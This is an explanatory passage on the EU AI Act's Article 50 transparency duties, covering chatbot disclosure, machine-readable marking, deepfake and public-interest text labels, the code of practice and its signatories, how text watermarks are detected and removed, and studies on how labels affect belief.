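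| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious; police work authorised by law |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; police work |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Police work permitted by law |
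| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest | Text with human review and editorial responsibility; police work; a lighter duty for art and satire |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give examples of what each duty covers.

### Chatbots and agents

The provider must build the notice into the system, and people must receive it no later than their first interaction. A line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is usually enough. The European Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, or a vague word such as "assistant". Companion apps, and chatbots that give health or financial advice, will probably have to repeat the notice during long conversations.

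A provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal do not. This standard is strict, since many customers already suspect that a chat window is automated, but the notice takes only one sentence and customers who don't suspect this need it most.

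The duty covers only direct interaction with an AI system. If an employee has AI draft her replies to customers, reviews them properly and sends them herself, the customers need no notice. The company must still give notice if she only has the opportunity to step in.

The European Commission says that AI agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts must disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. Naming the person or business they act for is useful to, for example, a restaurant owner who wants to know who will pay, but this requirement goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), so a court might not enforce it.

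The police may use an undercover AI agent in an online investigation if the law authorises it. A police chatbot through which the public reports crimes must still identify itself as AI.

### Marking generated content

The provider of a generative system must mark its output in a form that software can read and give people a way to check for the mark. This applies even when a private person uses the system to make a Christmas card. The grace period for systems that were on the market before August expired on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Providers do not have to mark content generated before 2 August.

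The exceptions for editing depend on whether the system changes what the content means. The European Commission draws the line as follows:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar or translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye or dust spots from a photo | Removing a person in a way that changes the photo's meaning |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Reducing noise in a recording | Generating speech in a particular person's voice |

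The exception for translation is generous, because a mistranslated sentence can distort a text more than a careful summary does.

Computer code, single words and short sequences of numbers also need no mark, so Tamsel's hiring tool can output a score of 64 without one. The Commission excludes an AI agent's intermediate reasoning steps too, so Article 50 does not help people see how an agent reached its answer.

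### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Some AI systems infer people's emotions or intentions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. Others use this data to sort people into categories, such as age groups. Whoever uses either kind of system must tell the people exposed to it, for instance with a pop-up before a computer game that records players' faces, or a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room.

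This duty shows how little Article 50 requires. The European Commission notes that the deployer does not have to give the reasons for using the system. A visitor to the exhibition learns that a camera will assign her to an age group, but not which group, how the software decides, or what the organisers do with the result. Data protection law may entitle her to some of this information.

The notice requirement also applies to older systems. An emotion recognition system on sale since 2024 may fall under the exemption for older high-risk systems, but people exposed to it have had a right to the notice since August.

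### Deepfakes

Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles "existing" people, animals, things, places or events and that someone could mistake for genuine or true. The deployer must label it so that people notice the label without a tool, so the provider's machine-readable mark is not enough.

The European Commission counts a realistic AI-generated video of a company's boss congratulating the staff as a deepfake. It also counts an AI-generated advertising image that makes a product look better than it is, but usually not an image of a real car in front of a generated landscape. A video of mice arguing about cheese does not count either, because nobody will believe it is real.

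The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, such as a realistic person invented by the software. This serves the law's purpose, since a fake flood in an invented village can frighten people as much as one in a real village. But it goes beyond the word's ordinary meaning, and an advertiser that uses invented people in its advertisements might persuade a court to read the word more narrowly.

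If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a film in which an actor has been digitally made to look younger does not need a label in every scene.

The largest gap is that someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to label it. The platform that spreads it has no such duty either, because it is not a deployer. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure. If the provider's mark survives the upload, it may be the only sign that AI made the deepfake.

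### Text on matters of public interest

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Examples include a newspaper's automatic summary of an article about a town council decision, and a storm warning that a weather service posts online. The duty does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

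Text needs no label if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The European Commission expects the review to include at least checking the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

This rule makes sense for accountability, because readers can complain to a named publisher if the article is wrong. But it makes the label less useful for telling how an article was written, since one without a label may come from a journalist or from a language model whose work an editor checked.

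### The code of practice and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which turns the second and fourth duties into practical measures. One section is for providers and the other is for deployers. Providers who sign promise to mark their output, offer detectors, and test both the marks and the detectors. Deployers who sign promise to use a visible icon with the letters "AI", either the EU's free design or an equivalent. For audio, they normally put a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning.

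The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign have to convince authorities that their own methods are good enough. According to the Commission, signatories must sign a section as a whole and can't pick individual promises from it.

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Meta had refused to sign the separate code for general-purpose models a year earlier. The published list does not include xAI, the image generator Midjourney or the voice generator ElevenLabs, though the legal duty applies to them too. The deployers that signed include Lufthansa,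 Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania.

### Signed metadata, watermarks and detectors

An image file can contain metadata, which is information about the image, such as the date and the camera. Under the code, the provider adds a digitally signed note that AI generated or changed the image.

To do this, the software computes a hash, a short code that depends on every detail of the content. It then uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash and the note. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the note. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says that C2PA, an open technical standard, is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata.

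A signature makes the note hard to forge but doesn't stop people from removing it. A screenshot copies the image without its metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they process an upload.

An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image. Watermarking software slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that a matching detector can find. Cropping or compressing the image damages the pattern but may leave enough of it to recognise. But detection is statistical, so it can be wrong.

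Bontcheva and colleagues conclude that no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements (effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability). The code therefore normally requires both metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs neither.

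A provider could also keep a record of everything its system produces and check suspicious content against it. According to Mondaq, a site for legal articles, a draft of the code let providers rely on such records where metadata and watermarks are unreliable, as with text. In the final version, these records are optional and never sufficient alone. This avoids a general archive of what chatbots have told users, but it leaves plain text with only one required mark.

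Signatories must offer their detectors free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Signatories may restrict detectors for text watermarks to experts such as journalists, researchers and schools, because the results can be misleading. A student accused of cheating might therefore be unable to run the detector herself.

A watermark detector generally recognises only the marks it was built for, so someone with a suspicious photo may have to try several companies' detectors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. The EU was still drafting common technical standards for marks when the grace period ended, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

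Forensic detectors look for traces of AI in content that has no mark. Bontcheva and colleagues judged them too immature to meet the legal requirements, so the code makes them optional.

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple way to watermark text. Before the language model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to select half of the vocabulary, seemingly at random, and makes the words in that half more likely. If the two halves would otherwise be equally likely, multiplying the probability of each favoured word by 2.33 and rescaling the total to 100% gives the favoured half a 70% chance. The reader sees no pattern because the favoured half changes from word to word.

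The detector uses the key to reconstruct the favoured half at each position, then counts how many words, *g*, belong to it. In a text of *T* words without the watermark, about half will do so by chance. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds that expectation:

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

If 140 of 200 words are favoured, then z = (140 − 100) / √50 = 5.7. Only about one in 130 million unmarked texts would have a count this high by chance, so this is a clear detection.

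If someone then rewrites the text so that only 112 favoured words remain, the score falls to (112 − 100) / √50 = 1.7. That is too low to prove that the text was watermarked, because about one in twenty unmarked texts scores at least as high. If a school treated this score as proof, it would wrongly accuse about 50 of every 1,000 students who had written their own essays.

Longer texts are easier to detect. If 56% of the words are favoured, as in the rewritten text, 800 words give a score of 3.4, which chance produces only about once in 3,000 texts. A 50-word text reaches just 2.8 even if nobody has edited it and 70% of its words are favoured. This is why the code exempts very short texts. (Real systems count tokens instead of words.)

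Predictable text is also difficult to watermark. After "The capital of France is", a language model assigns almost all the probability to one word, and the watermark can hardly change that word without making the answer wrong.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject some users' fear that watermarks make the writing worse. Google DeepMind tested its own watermarking method, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million answers from the Gemini chatbot, and users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally (Dathathri et al., *Nature*, 2024).

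### How well marks survive, and how many services use them

Metadata often fails to reach the viewer. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, including its C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real. The same year, the online publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on large platforms, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them.

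Watermarks survive routine changes to an image better but are vulnerable to deliberate attacks. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that removes image watermarks without information about how they work. Among the toughest watermarks they tested, the highest detection rate after the attack was 43%.

Text watermarks are easier to remove. Xia Han and colleagues found in 2025 that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, makes SynthID-Text much harder to detect. Anyone with a second chatbot can do either in seconds. The code requires watermarks to withstand both only "to the extent technically feasible", so a provider may comply even if paraphrasing or translation defeats its watermark.

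Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for a 2025 paper and found that only 38% marked their output adequately. The marking duty did not yet apply at the time. Several large developers have since signed the code, promising to follow it, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out what has changed.

Until marks are more common and durable, the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that an image did not come from AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images on a website are AI-generated and 60 of those still carry a detectable mark. Of the 940 images without one, 140 are AI-generated. Finding no mark therefore lowers the probability that an image came from AI only from 20% to about 15%.

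### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels can make people more cautious about misleading images. In a study published in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with such images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post.

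Labels seem to do less to make written arguments less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, also in 2025, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. One group was told that an AI model had written the message, another that a human expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author. Nearly all who saw a label believed it, but the messages changed opinions by about the same amount in every group.

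The two results are compatible. A photograph is evidence for a claim only if it records a real event, so learning that software made it removes a reason to believe the claim. The quality of an argument about taxes, however, doesn't depend on who wrote it. This limits what labels on public-interest text can achieve, particularly when the text is persuasive but its facts are wrong.

Even for video, knowing that AI made the content may not stop it from influencing people. In experiments that Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who had received a warning and believed the warning.

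Labels also affect belief in true claims and in content that has no label. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU in 2025. Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in both false and accurate claims. People found false claims next to real, unlabelled photographs more credible when other images carried labels.

Bontcheva and colleagues state that a label is meant to show the origin of a text or image, not its trustworthiness. Readers evidently confuse the two. Someone who posts a genuine photo of an old flood and claims the flood happened yesterday does not have to add an AI label, and the labels on other people's pictures may make the lie more convincing because this one has none.
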